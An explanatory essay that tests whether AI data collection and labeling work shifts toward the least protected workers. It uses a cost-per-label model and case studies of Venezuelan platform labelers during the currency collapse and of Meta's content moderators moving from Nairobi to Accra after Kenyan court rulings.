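# Does AI data collection move toward the least protected people?

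## The claim and how it can be tested

Data work is paid human work that produces, labels or checks the data that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most current systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and people prepare many of those examples. Workers outline pedestrians in street scenes, transcribe speech, and judge which of two chatbot answers is better. AI companies buy most of this work from outside suppliers, and much of it takes place in lower-income countries, including India, Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Companies also pay people for data about themselves, such as recordings of their faces, voices, eyes or hands.

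Critics argue that the work goes to these countries because companies look for weak protection. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a study from Germany's development agency, accuses companies of "jurisdictional arbitrage", which means exploiting the differences between legal systems when deciding where to place work. The rival explanation is that wages in these countries are low, many people speak English or French, and graduates outnumber graduate jobs, so the work might have gone there under any set of laws. Under either explanation, the work would go to roughly the same countries, so a list of countries is not enough to tell the two apart. GIZ gives both explanations in one sentence, where it describes collection and labeling as going to countries with limited data protection rules and lower costs.

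### One image, from client to worker and back

Suppose a company that develops self-driving cars has a video frame of a busy crossing and needs an outline around every pedestrian. This is the lead company, which buys the data work and builds the product. Its own engineers could draw the outlines, but their time is expensive. So it sends the frame out with written instructions on details such as whether a person half hidden by a van counts and how tight the outline must be.

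The frame can go to an outsourcing firm, whose employees usually work in a supervised office, or to a labor platform, a website or app that hands tasks to people it treats as independent contractors. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) describes the office route, based on fieldwork in Kenya and Uganda at Sama, an outsourcing firm that specializes in labeling images. Some workers there sort the material and pick out the frames worth labeling. An annotator then draws the outline, which may be a plain rectangle or, for demanding clients, a boundary accurate to the pixel. A quality analyst, often a former annotator on slightly higher pay, checks the outline, and a supervisor checks the analyst's work. Every project had to aim for at least 95% accuracy, and some self-driving clients wanted 98 or 99%. When the instructions did not cover a case,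 the question went to the client. The client also audited finished work, returned what fell short, and used the rest to train its model. Workers may see similar images later, when they check the trained model's output.

On a general-purpose platform, workers rarely get training for the task. The client does most of the quality control and can refuse to pay for work it judges poor.

Throughout, "quality" means doing what the client expects. People in the labeling business gave versions of this definition in interviews for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). The lead company therefore decides what a correct label is, and its prices and deadlines limit the time a worker can spend on one. It rarely employs that worker. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research group SOMO, counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply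 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The work can be passed down further from there. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an Indian company whose Bangalore head office wins projects and passes them to six centers in smaller cities and towns. Workers at the end of the chain often do not know whose product they are building, partly because of confidentiality terms.

### Two kinds of protection, on paper and in practice

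Drawing the outline is an example of annotation, which means attaching labels or judgments to data that already exist. In data generation, the person also supplies the raw material. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) gives an example from speech recognition, where some workers record their own voices and others transcribe the recordings and mark features such as background noise. Both groups sell their time, but the speakers also hand over recordings of their voices, which may identify them for years.

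People whose data are collected for AI may need labor protection, consent protection or both. Labor protection covers pay, hours, safety, dismissal and the freedom to organize. Consent protection covers whether a person knew what data about her were for, could refuse without a penalty, and can withdraw the data later. Someone who lets a company scan her face once for a fee may have no employer, so labor law does little for her. A worker whose employer films her hands on the job needs both kinds of protection. A country can be strict about one and lax about the other, so no single ranking shows where people are "least protected".

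The text of a law also doesn't show which rights a person can enforce. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, used an index of collective labor rights in 148 developing countries that scores laws and practices separately. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.20.

Data work shows the same gap. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 workers. Nearly all who gave a location were in Kenya, and almost all respondents had been content moderators, who review social media posts and whose decisions often become training data for automated filters. Of those who answered the questions on hours, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, the standard in national law, and 61% said they worked more than eight. These answers show why written law is a poor measure of protection, but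 the sample is a weak basis for estimating how common the gap is, because a union circulated the questionnaire through its own network and most respondents no longer had jobs.

To test the claim, protection has to mean the rights a person can enforce in practice, because even good consent and labour laws may not cover her data or her work. Participants in GIZ's African consultation saw Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act as a regional benchmark but said it had limited force over data that cross borders. Experts consulted for GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) reported that South Asian data workers on platforms commonly count as independent contractors, which puts them outside minimum-wage rules and social security.

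### Four tests

The claim that data collection moves toward the least protected people combines several claims, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for the rest. Four tests, of level, direction, selection and cause, separate them.

*Level* is whether the work clusters where protection is weak. It is the easiest to check and proves the least. Pidoux and colleagues found data-work firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, which shows that the work is present there but not that it is concentrated there. India has a lot of data work, but it also has a large population and an old outsourcing industry, so a raw count means little without a baseline. Company addresses are also misleading, because 20 of the 30 intermediaries on Silva's list have their headquarters in the United States, though many such companies recruit worldwide.

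*Direction* is about whether work moves when conditions change. If protection rises in one place, work may leave for somewhere with weaker protection, and if a crisis strikes, work may arrive. This test can distinguish between the explanations because laws, court rulings and currency collapses have dates. If work leaves soon after a ruling and wages have not changed, wages are a poor explanation for the departure.

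Real cases rarely test the claim cleanly. US workers who trained Google's AI through the supplier Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google announced that it was ending Appen's contract. Google cited efficiency and said new suppliers would take over. The order of events fits the claim, but this is at best a partial test, because the workers had gained higher pay rather than a new legal right, and the public account does not show where the new suppliers' workers lived. Crises are hard to interpret for a different reason. They can make people accept terms they would have refused a year earlier, even if the law has not changed. Those people's enforceable protection has still shrunk, because a right to refuse does little to protect someone who cannot afford to use it.

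*Selection* concerns who does the work within a country. The weakest groups might be migrants, women shut out of other jobs, or people in poor rural districts. Egypt shows a different pattern. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of the platform workers surveyed were men, 74% were between 18 and 34, and 60% had a science or technical degree. Yet three in four depended on platform income to pay their bills. An educated man can be better placed than most of his compatriots and still be unable to turn down a task. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that the same tasks can be the main livelihood of a highly educated worker in a collapsing economy and extra income for a woman in an informal labor market. Early fieldwork published by the Australian ADM+S Centre in 2026 suggests that precarious job markets and marginal social status push young people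 in China and Australia into labeling, though it rests on ten interviews.

*Cause* is the hardest part of the claim to test, because wages, language, skill, connectivity or the need for varied data might have sent the work to the same place anyway. GIZ attributes India's role to a mature outsourcing industry, widespread English and many graduates, none of which is a gap in the law. A company that wants its voice assistant to understand Kenyan accents has to record Kenyans, however strict Kenya's rules are. Egyptian platform workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, close to the national average of $1.01, roughly as one would expect if companies were simply paying local wages. Tubaro and colleagues take this kind of comparison furthest, across three continents, in *Where does AI come from?* (2025).

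Even if wages clearly explained where data collection moves, weak protection could still be part of the cause. Pay stays lower where workers cannot organize or enforce a minimum wage, so part of what looks like a wage effect may be an effect of weak protection.

### What a usable label costs

A simple model shows where protection could matter to a buyer's decision:

cost per usable label = (pay + review + compliance) / share accepted

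Pay is what the worker receives for one label, review is the cost of checking it, and compliance is the cost of meeting legal rules. The division accounts for labels the buyer pays for but throws away. All numbers below are illustrative, and compliance starts at zero everywhere to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Site | Pay | Review | Compliance | Share accepted | Cost per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
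| A (low wage) | 10¢ | 5¢ | 0¢ | 70% | about 21¢ |
| B (high wage) | 60¢ | 5¢ | 0¢ | 95% | about 68¢ |
| A after a new rule | 10¢ | 5¢ | 5¢ | 70% | about 29¢ |
| C (same as A, no rule) | 10¢ | 5¢ | 0¢ | 70% | about 21¢ |

Site B does much better work than Site A but still costs three times as much. The sixfold pay gap is realistic. GIZ cites 2023 reporting that US contractors earned about $15 an hour on tasks for ChatGPT, while Kenyan workers earned under $2 an hour on similar tasks.

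Suppose a government imposes a rule at A that adds 5 cents to the cost of each label. A's cost rises by a third but is still less than half of B's. Compliance would have to cost about 33 cents a label, more than three times the worker's pay, to make A as expensive as B, and few labor laws cost nearly that much. But C is now 7 cents cheaper than A for identical work. The rule therefore gives the buyer a reason to move the work to the neighboring country, but not back to the rich one.

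Protection may matter little in the choice between rich and poor countries but a good deal in the choice among low-wage ones. A shift from California to Nairobi is weak evidence for the claim, because the wage gap alone would explain it. A shift between two countries with similar wages but different protections would be much stronger evidence.

Some of the factors the model leaves out change the answer. If the 5 cents paid for training or rest that raised A's accepted share from 70% to about 93%, the cost would fall back to roughly 21 cents and the rule would add no net cost. On platforms where clients do not pay for rejected work, pay is not divided by the accepted share, so a usable label at A costs 10 + 5/0.70, or about 17 cents, and workers go unpaid for rejected labels. Moving also costs money. Switching from A to C saves about $71,000 on a million usable labels, which a buyer could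 easily spend on training a new workforce for a difficult task, so simple tasks should move more readily than skilled ones.

Buyers also see the price they pay a supplier but not the wage its workers receive. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of corporate statements on modern slavery, researchers estimated that they paid their labeling supplier at least $18 per hour of annotation. They inferred that the annotators received a fair wage after the supplier's costs, but gave no figure. Such a supplier can cover part of the cost of a new rule by accepting a lower margin or by cutting workers' pay.

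To comply, a company generating data must, among other things, explain the purpose and delete data on request. Stricter consent rules also lead some people to decline, so the company must approach more people for each usable recording.

### The "race to the bottom"

The shift from A to C resembles an old worry about trade, the "race to the bottom". Governments compete for mobile business by weakening their standards or not enforcing them, and each cut puts pressure on the next country. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the argument back to the French statesman Jacques Necker in 1788. That argument is about what governments do, whereas the claim about data work is mainly about where companies go. A company can settle in a weakly protected country whose government never lowered its standards. Silva connects the two by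 arguing that work that crosses borders so quickly pushes countries to weaken their labor protections.

Evidence from other industries is divided. Davies and Vadlamannati found that between 1985 and 2002, developing countries lowered their labor standards when others did, more in enforcement than in written law, and especially where standards were already low. The effect was modest. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere was associated with a 3.8% fall at home. In *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, Mosley and Uno (2007) found that foreign investment was associated with stronger labor rights and trade competition with weaker ones. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi objected that earlier studies had not separated reactions to a rival's decline from reactions to its improvement. After separating them and using better measures of which countries compete, they found no evidence that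 export competition had caused a race to the bottom. They add that other kinds of competition need their own study.

A theoretical model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) suggests one way to reconcile some of this. In it, opening up to trade raises standards overall, because richer workers want better conditions. But when another country joins the world market, standards fall in countries that closely resemble it and improve in those that do not, which is the same relation as between A and C.

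This evidence doesn't settle the question for data work. The index behind the first two studies covers unions, strikes and collective bargaining, but not minimum wages, working conditions or consent to data collection. It also stops in 2002, before the first data-work platforms existed. A government that wants data-work jobs may also never pass the rule, which economists call "regulatory chill", and there is then no date on which to base a test of direction. Data work should be quicker to move than sewing, because a clothing brand that changes countries has to find another factory, while a labeling task can go to anyone with a computer and an internet connection. But some tasks require a particular language, accent or specialist knowledge, so they depend more on particular people than sewing does.

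## Venezuela: labeling work during an economic collapse

Labeling work spread through Venezuela in about two years, while the national currency was losing nearly all its value. The country had no outsourcing tradition to attract the work. *Where does AI come from?* notes that computing services made up only 0.02% of Venezuela's exports between 2005 and 2010. So a mature outsourcing industry, which helps explain India's role in labeling, cannot explain Venezuela's.

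### Carmakers' demand and the fall of the bolivar

Around 2017, carmakers developing self-driving cars began paying for huge numbers of labeled street scenes and wanted at least 99% of the labels to be correct. *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt, 2019) describes the specialized labor platforms that grew up to serve them. Mighty AI ran a worker site called Spare5, Hive ran Hive Micro, and Scale AI ran Remotasks. Appen, an older Australian company, adapted its business to the new market.

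In mid-2018 Scale advertised labeling every pixel of an image for $6.40, a job that could take a person up to two hours without software help. For an image that took two hours, the client paid $3.20 per hour of work, which had to cover checking and profit as well as the worker's pay. Schmidt concluded that the platforms could not pay a Western minimum wage and stay profitable. The platforms invested in software that drew rough outlines for people to correct, and looked for workers they could pay less.

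Venezuela had many educated people with internet access, and hyperinflation was wiping out their salaries. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, describes Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who was studying oil and gas engineering when she joined Appen for extra money. By the time she graduated, the oil job she had been offered no longer covered basic living costs. Like many others, she worked on a laptop that the government had once handed out to schoolchildren. According to Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, many Venezuelans may also have turned to online work because the country had few of the local platforms, such as delivery apps, that provide work elsewhere.

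Schmidt used Alexa, an Amazon tool that showed which countries a website's visitors came from, to estimate what share of the workers were Venezuelan. The share was about 75% at Spare5 throughout 2018, and at Hive it rose from 55% to 75% during the year. Hive's chief executive told Schmidt that the platform had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 workers in the first half of 2018, and Schmidt inferred that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work on the two sites.

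These figures measure web traffic, so a person refreshing an empty task page counts as much as one drawing outlines. Later accounts have also applied the 75% figure too broadly. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* (2025) applied it to Scale AI too, but in Schmidt's data the Philippines and India each supplied 31% of the Remotasks crowd in 2018.

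### Remotasks arrives, 2019 to 2021

Scale first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya, then turned to Venezuela in 2019, after signups from the country had begun to rise. Hao and Hernández reported that its executives saw a chance to make one of the world's cheapest labor markets a hub for labeling lidar, the three-dimensional laser scans that many self-driving cars use. Scale advertised on social media and gave out referral codes. Later that year Uber bought Mighty AI and restricted access to Spare5, and many Spare5 workers moved to Remotasks.

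In early 2020 Scale created a Remotasks page just for Venezuela and invited workers to join Remotasks Plus, which offered training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. The company said it wanted to help Venezuelans through a historic hardship. At first, Scale offered these workers better terms than its usual piece rates.

*How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, analyzes Remotasks' records of hours, quality, bonuses and payments for every participant in Remotasks Plus. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and for many people the work went from a side job to their main income. The criteria for bonuses and penalties were often unclear. A few months in, Scale stopped paying for hours beyond 60 a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021, participation fell, and it closed the program in April. Scale told workers that Remotasks Plus had been an experiment. Many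 said they never received their last payment. Scale disputed this, saying its records showed nothing outstanding.

The available pay figures come from different platforms and different kinds of evidence:

| Period | Who was paid | Pay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Experienced labelers worldwide | $1 to $2 an hour | Schmidt, from interviews and worker forums |
| 2018 | Three Venezuelans on Spare5 | $1.50 to $2 an hour | Schmidt, from interviews |
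| By 2022 | Venezuelans on Remotasks, on average | Just over 90 cents an hour | A Scale executive, to MIT Technology Review |
| 2025 | Fuentes, in Colombia, on Appen | 5 to 25 cents a task | Rest of World |

The first three rows do not establish a trend. Mighty AI had recommended most of the workers Schmidt interviewed because they were especially successful, whereas Scale's figure is an average. A beginner could earn far less than either. Hernández opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela, spent two hours on a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each, and ended up with 11 cents.

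Better evidence that pay fell comes from people who stayed on one platform. Two of Schmidt's interviewees, in Brazil and Italy, said the price of some Spare5 tasks had dropped from 5 cents to 2 since the Venezuelans arrived. One saw her weekly earnings fall from $100 to $50, partly because fewer tasks were available.

### How a crisis lowers pay

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she will take a job, and it depends mainly on what else she could earn. One worker told Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) that the monthly salary in Venezuela had been $30, which is about 19 cents an hour over 160 hours of work. A platform paying 90 cents an hour therefore offered nearly five times the local wage, although hardly anyone in a rich country would have accepted it. The bolivar's fall made the platform's rate attractive by reducing what workers could earn elsewhere.

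Hyperinflation also made dollars more valuable than the exchange rate alone suggests. A salary in bolivars could lose much of its value before the worker spent it, while dollars in an online account kept theirs. A family with no savings left could not go a month without income while looking for better work.

A currency collapse can also weaken a legal protection without any change in the law. If a government sets its minimum wage in bolivars and does not raise it as fast as prices rise, the minimum wage buys less and less. Appen's chief technology officer told Hao and Hernández that the company adjusted its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lived. Under that policy, pay per task would fall if the minimum wage fell in dollar terms.

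One person willing to accept low pay has little effect on prices, but with hundreds of thousands of them, platforms could offer less for a task and still fill it within minutes. All three Venezuelans Schmidt interviewed had recruited friends and relatives, knowing that this would probably lower the pay for their own work.

Workers kept even less than the advertised price. A worker who labels 100 objects an hour at 2 cents each would earn $2 an hour if nothing went wrong, but under piece rates she bears any losses. If rejected labels and power cuts take 15%, she earns $1.70. If she also spends an unpaid hour waiting for tasks for every hour she works, that falls to 85 cents. If she then loses 10% converting the money, she keeps about 77 cents. These percentages are illustrative, but workers described each loss.

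Workers also had trouble withdrawing their earnings. Appen let them withdraw only once they had earned $10, so Fuentes, who made $6 to $8 in some weeks, had to wait. Most Venezuelan shops did not accept payments from electronic wallets, so workers had to go through brokers or a black market full of scams and high commissions. If a platform suspended an account, the worker lost any money not yet withdrawn.

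### Captchas, selfies and a quota

Tubaro and colleagues surveyed and interviewed platform workers across the Spanish-speaking world and found Venezuelans in the lowest-paid segments of the market. Some solved captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. A worker who solves one every ten seconds makes $0.18 to $0.54 an hour. Some of this work doesn't help build AI. Attackers can hire people to solve the captchas that protect a website, and Venezuelans also earned money by liking and reviewing online content for marketing.

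Others generated data by taking selfies for face recognition datasets, at $3 to $5 a set. The people interviewed worried about what else companies might do with their faces. At Scale's average of just over 90 cents an hour, a set of selfies paid as much as three to five hours of labeling. Because this was one of the better offers available, it's hard to tell how freely people agreed to it.

The same study found that one platform had introduced a quota giving Venezuelans access to only 10% of the tasks in international data projects. Of the study's findings, this one fits least well with the idea that work always moves to the least protected people. The platform wanted to diversify its workforce and control the quality of Venezuelan work, which it considered unsatisfactory. The researchers thought the quality problems came mostly from unstable electricity, slow internet and old computers.

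The platform turned away the cheapest and least protected workers it had found, which suggests that companies don't simply look for such workers. The cost of a usable label helps to explain the decision. The low-wage site in the earlier example paid 10 cents a label, and each usable label cost about 21 cents. Suppose another site pays only 5 cents a label, but power cuts and slow connections reduce the accepted share to 40%. With the same 5 cents for review, each usable label costs (5 + 5) / 0.40, or 25 cents, which is more than at the first site even though the pay is half as much.

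Diversity can also matter, because a voice or face dataset drawn mostly from one country may work badly elsewhere, however little the people in it were paid.

The quota did not improve the workers' bargaining position. It made Venezuelans compete with one another for fewer tasks and pushed out those who were too slow to finish before a project filled up. Some wrote scripts to get around it or used software to hide their location, and risked losing their accounts and earnings. Many also believed that platforms paid them less than Colombians for the same tasks. A Scale executive denied that Remotasks set pay by geography, and the evidence for a pay gap is mainly what workers told each other. The quota was temporary and applied on a single platform, which the study does not name. It is a counterexample to the simple claim that AI data collection moves toward the least protected people, but it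 doesn't show that platforms in general avoided Venezuelans.

### Extraction or a lifeline

Julián Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale, makes the most developed case against the platforms. Posada (2026) argues in *Platform Extractivism* that they are "engines of extraction" rooted in colonial inequalities. "Extractivism" usually refers to economies organized around exporting raw materials, such as Venezuela's oil, with most of the profit going elsewhere. In Posada's account, the platforms took advantage of economic instability and targeted vulnerable people to extract value from their labor. The book draws on web traffic, the platforms' labeling instructions, and interviews with 38 data workers.

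Its first chapter, which Posada excerpted as *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), follows a family who had emigrated to Colombia, lost their work there in the pandemic and returned to Venezuela. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on Hive and earned 18 cents labeling street scenes. His father, a computer science teacher, made just over $2 on his first day, and soon both parents and both children were working. In December 2020 they earned $20 in a day by labeling objects in footage of apartments, a better-paid task. Within months that task had disappeared and rates had fallen sharply. By summer 2021 they were no longer earning the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw any money.

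This family illustrates Posada's argument. They had reorganized the household around work that the platforms could reprice or remove at any time, and they had no contract to appeal to. The law did not keep a 13-year-old from labeling roads at home. In an interview with Democracy Now! (2026), Posada said that pay during the pandemic was as low as 50 cents an hour and described entire communities that depended on data work.

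But the same family told Posada they were grateful for the income the platforms had once provided. The worker who spoke to Global Voices said he could earn in one day what others earned in a month. Schmidt called the work a lifeline, and the three Venezuelans interviewed for that study were seen by their neighbors as relatively well off. Fuentes told Hao and Hernández, "I've survived because of this platform." Without the platforms, many of these people would have had less money, and it would have been in a currency that was losing value.

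The two sides are partly answering different questions. Defenders compare platform work with the other jobs Venezuelans could get, and platform work is often better. Posada is concerned with how the platforms and their workers divided the gains, and who could change the terms. A worker can be much better off at 90 cents an hour than at 19 and still receive a small part of what the client pays. The defense is also weaker for workers who joined late. On Appen, tasks for new accounts became so rare that people bought established accounts on an underground market, which could get them banned.

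Posada's word "targeting" describes Scale's campaign of 2019 and 2020 fairly well. It fits less well in 2018, when people found Spare5 and Hive largely through friends, forums and online searches. Schmidt called Venezuela an "inadvertent" supplier of cheap labor. The platforms benefited from a crisis they had not caused and, at first, had not sought out.

### Fewer tasks

By 2025, the workers' main complaint was too little work. Workers and researchers told Rest of World that generative AI had made such jobs scarce and poorly paid. Fuentes, who moved to Colombia in 2019, said she sometimes waited weeks or even months for a task. She and 19 other Venezuelans had formed a WhatsApp group to alert one another when one appeared, and they took turns watching at night. That October she told AFP (2025) that a company still owed her around $900 for three months of work, after a change to its payroll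 software.

A mid-2025 survey of 30 Latin American annotators, reported in *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025), is consistent with this. Half of them said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is small and self-selected, and Mushro was affiliated with Sapien AI, a labeling company. The shortage may also have causes other than AI. Soon after the pandemic began, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, Fuentes noticed her Appen task queue emptying as more workers joined the platform.

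### Venezuela on the four tests

Venezuela is one of the strongest cases on *level*. It has less than half a percent of the world's population but supplied about three quarters of the workforce on two platforms in 2018, if web traffic is a fair guide. The concentration did not extend to the whole industry. Playment, another platform Schmidt studied, drew its workers entirely from India.

The result on *direction* is mixed. Venezuelans took up labeling work as the currency collapsed, and Hive's Venezuelan share grew by 20 percentage points in a year. This fits the claim, because people were becoming less able to refuse bad terms. Later events fit it less well. By 2022 Venezuela's share of Remotasks logins was falling, while Scale ran training camps in Asia, Africa and elsewhere in Latin America. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the work left because Venezuelans had gained new rights.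 The falling share may also mean only that Remotasks was growing faster in other countries.

The claim is weaker on *selection*. The people who got the work included engineering students, a teacher and a prospective dentist. They needed a computer, an internet connection and enough education to follow complicated instructions, which shut out many poorer Venezuelans. They were vulnerable because they had lost the careers they had trained for. The children are the clearest exception to this pattern.

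The collapse in local wages explains the timing better than any feature of Venezuelan law. Schmidt attributed the boom to poverty combined with good infrastructure, and expected another country to take Venezuela's place as crises moved around the world. Weak protection had more effect on how workers were treated after they joined. Because they had no employment contracts, Scale could withdraw a minimum wage after about a year, and a worker could spend eight months disputing a missing payment before customer service marked the case as resolved without paying her.

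## Kenya and Ghana: Meta's contractors before and after the lawsuits

Venezuelan labelers had no employer they could sue. In Nairobi, the people who worked on Meta's contracts were employees of outsourcing firms, and many sued both their employer and Meta. Kenya is a better test than Venezuela of whether data work moves toward less protected people, because Meta moved some of its work after the courts had ruled.

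### Why the work came to Nairobi

The best known of these firms is Sama, the image-labeling company that Muldoon and colleagues studied. It is based in San Francisco, but 97% of its staff worked in Africa by 2023. Coda Story (2023), an online magazine, attributed Nairobi's appeal to an educated, mostly English-speaking workforce and a troubled economy that left people desperate for jobs. The city also attracts workers from across the continent, so one office could cover many African languages. Reliable internet was another attraction, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub*.

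Donor funding also helped attract the work to Kenya. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes how the Rockefeller Foundation and the International Finance Corporation backed "impact sourcing", in which firms hire young people from poor neighborhoods to do digital work for foreign clients. Rockefeller gave Sama about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015. None of these attractions is a gap in the law. Sama was also donor-funded and provided health care and a pension, so its employees seem unlikely to have been the least protected workers.

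The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar tested whether the jobs made people better off. They randomly split 1,115 young applicants for Sama's training course into three groups. One got the training and a referral to a job at Sama, one got only the training, and the third served as a comparison group. By Vota's account, people with a referral earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, and women with a referral earned 60% more. Those with only the training earned no more than the comparison group, even after two and a half years. Jobs at Sama's office paid about $301 a month plus benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

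So the gain came much more from the job than from the training. People who had left Sama also earned more, but they had left one at a time and were not a random group.

Sama's wages were good for Nairobi but very low by San Francisco standards. The company told Coda Story that its moderators made between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. In 2018 its founder had argued against raising pay, saying that higher wages would distort the local labor market and might push up food and housing prices where the workers lived.

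Sama also labeled data for OpenAI, to help keep violent and abusive material out of ChatGPT. GIZ's figure of under $2 an hour for Kenyan pay comes from reporting on this work. Sama dropped the contract in early 2022. Vota, drawing on *Time* magazine's reporting, writes that most of the roughly three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid projects and the others lost their jobs. The OpenAI work had evidently paid better than much of Sama's other labeling.

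Most of the evidence from Nairobi concerns content moderation, which is related to data work but not strictly part of it. It is relevant because moderators' decisions also help train automated filters, and because moderators and data workers at Sama shared an office and a client.

### Sama leaves moderation and Majorel takes over

Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in the *Financial Times* that Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and that Sama put around 1,500 people on the work. Within two years, Sama's Nairobi staff were also reviewing some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms. Moderators made hundreds of decisions in an eight-hour shift, with 60 to 70 seconds for each. Coda Story describes one moderator, an Ethiopian science teacher it calls Wabe, who opened a video of a massacre in his home country and recognized people he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute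 break, and his supervisor refused.

In 2019 a moderator named Daniel Motaung led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. According to Vota, Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that Motaung had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

Motaung sued in Nairobi's employment court on May 10, 2022. His demands included compensation, protection of union rights and an independent human rights audit of the office, according to BHRRC, a center that tracks human rights claims against companies. He also asked for outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, which would have removed much of the financial reason for outsourcing.

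Meta asked the court to drop it from the case because the company is not registered in Kenya. Before the court ruled, Sama told its staff on January 10, 2023 that it would stop moderation and focus on labeling. Around 200 people stood to lose their jobs, and several would also lose their work permits. In February the court refused to drop Meta from the case.

Meta stayed in Nairobi at that point and handed the moderation to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm that also moderated TikTok videos from an office in the city. Sama's moderators tried to apply to Majorel for what were in effect their old jobs, but say it had blacklisted them. BHRRC also records an allegation that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. The court has not yet decided whether either allegation is true.

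Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* counts 260 redundancies and calls them a sham because the work continued under another contractor. Foxglove is a British legal nonprofit that supports the moderators in court, so this is one side's account.

More than 180 of the moderators challenged the redundancies. On March 21, 2023, a judge temporarily suspended the redundancies, and in April the court upheld that order and ruled that it could hear the claim against Meta. Kenya's Court of Appeal has since agreed that people can sue Meta in the country, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether Meta mistreated anyone.

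In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT agreed to form a union. In August, a judge sent the moderators and Meta to mediation, which broke down on October 16, when the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of scuttling the talks. Sometime after the March order, Meta took the moderation out of Kenya altogether. Foxglove says it did so instead of honoring the order to keep the moderators' contracts in place.

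### The site in Accra

Meta kept the new location secret. In April 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) and the *Guardian* traced the work to Accra, Ghana. The employer was again Majorel, which the outsourcing company Teleperformance had bought in 2023. About 150 people worked at the site, according to the *Guardian* report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished.

Pay at the two sites is hard to compare because the companies describe it differently. Tech Labari's *Meta Faces Lawsuits in Ghana Over Moderators' Mental Health* reports that the *Guardian* saw contracts for Accra moderators with base pay starting at just over £64 ($80) a month. Over 160 hours, that is 50 cents an hour, about a third of the lowest rate Sama gave for Nairobi. But the Accra moderators could also earn bonuses, which Foxglove says made up much of their pay. To get the full bonus, they had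 to meet targets that sometimes left them 20 seconds per video.

Teleperformance disputes that the pay is low. It told TBIJ that base pay was more than double the minimum wage, and Tech Labari reports its claim that moderators earned up to 16 times that minimum. If both claims are right, the minimum wage is below $40 a month and the best-paid moderators made at most about $640. Sama's top rate in Nairobi comes to about $600 for 160 hours, so the best-paid people at the two sites may have earned similar amounts. In Accra, however, most of that money would have come on top of the starting base pay, and some of it depended on targets.

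Both contractors imposed strict secrecy. Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian who had come to Nairobi to study psychology, signed an agreement with Sama under which she could face legal consequences if she told anyone she was reviewing Facebook content. Moderators in Accra said they could not tell even their families whom they worked for. Their managers told them to call Meta "the client" and, by Foxglove's account, warned that Meta might end the contract if they pushed back, which the moderators had good reason to believe after what had happened in Nairobi.

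Many moderators at both sites came from other countries, which made losing the job more dangerous. In Nairobi, a foreign worker's permit could depend on the job. In Accra, the moderators also lived in company housing. Foxglove found them living two to a room, with no clean water and limited electricity, though Teleperformance says the housing is upscale.

Companies and moderators disagree just as sharply about psychological care. Sama said it offered unlimited mental health support, while its former moderators said they had too little access to counselors. At Majorel's Nairobi office, a TikTok moderator stopped going to individual therapy after a manager brought up something she had told the therapist in confidence. In Accra, moderators needed a manager's approval to step away after a disturbing video, and Foxglove says managers often refused. Teleperformance points to its wellbeing program.

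Lawyers who visited the Accra workers told TBIJ that the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years working with moderators. They may be right, but Foxglove was preparing to sue and raising money for the investigation when it published its account. The contracts are better evidence, and they support a narrower conclusion. Both sites had time pressure, secrecy and disputes over counseling. Accra stands out for its low guaranteed pay and its workers' dependence on their employer for housing.

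### Did the lawsuits cause the move?

The order of events suggests that the rulings mattered more than the first lawsuit. Sama gave up moderation eight months after Motaung sued, and Meta replaced it with another contractor in the same city. Meta left Kenya only after a judge suspended the redundancies and the court ruled that Meta itself could be sued.

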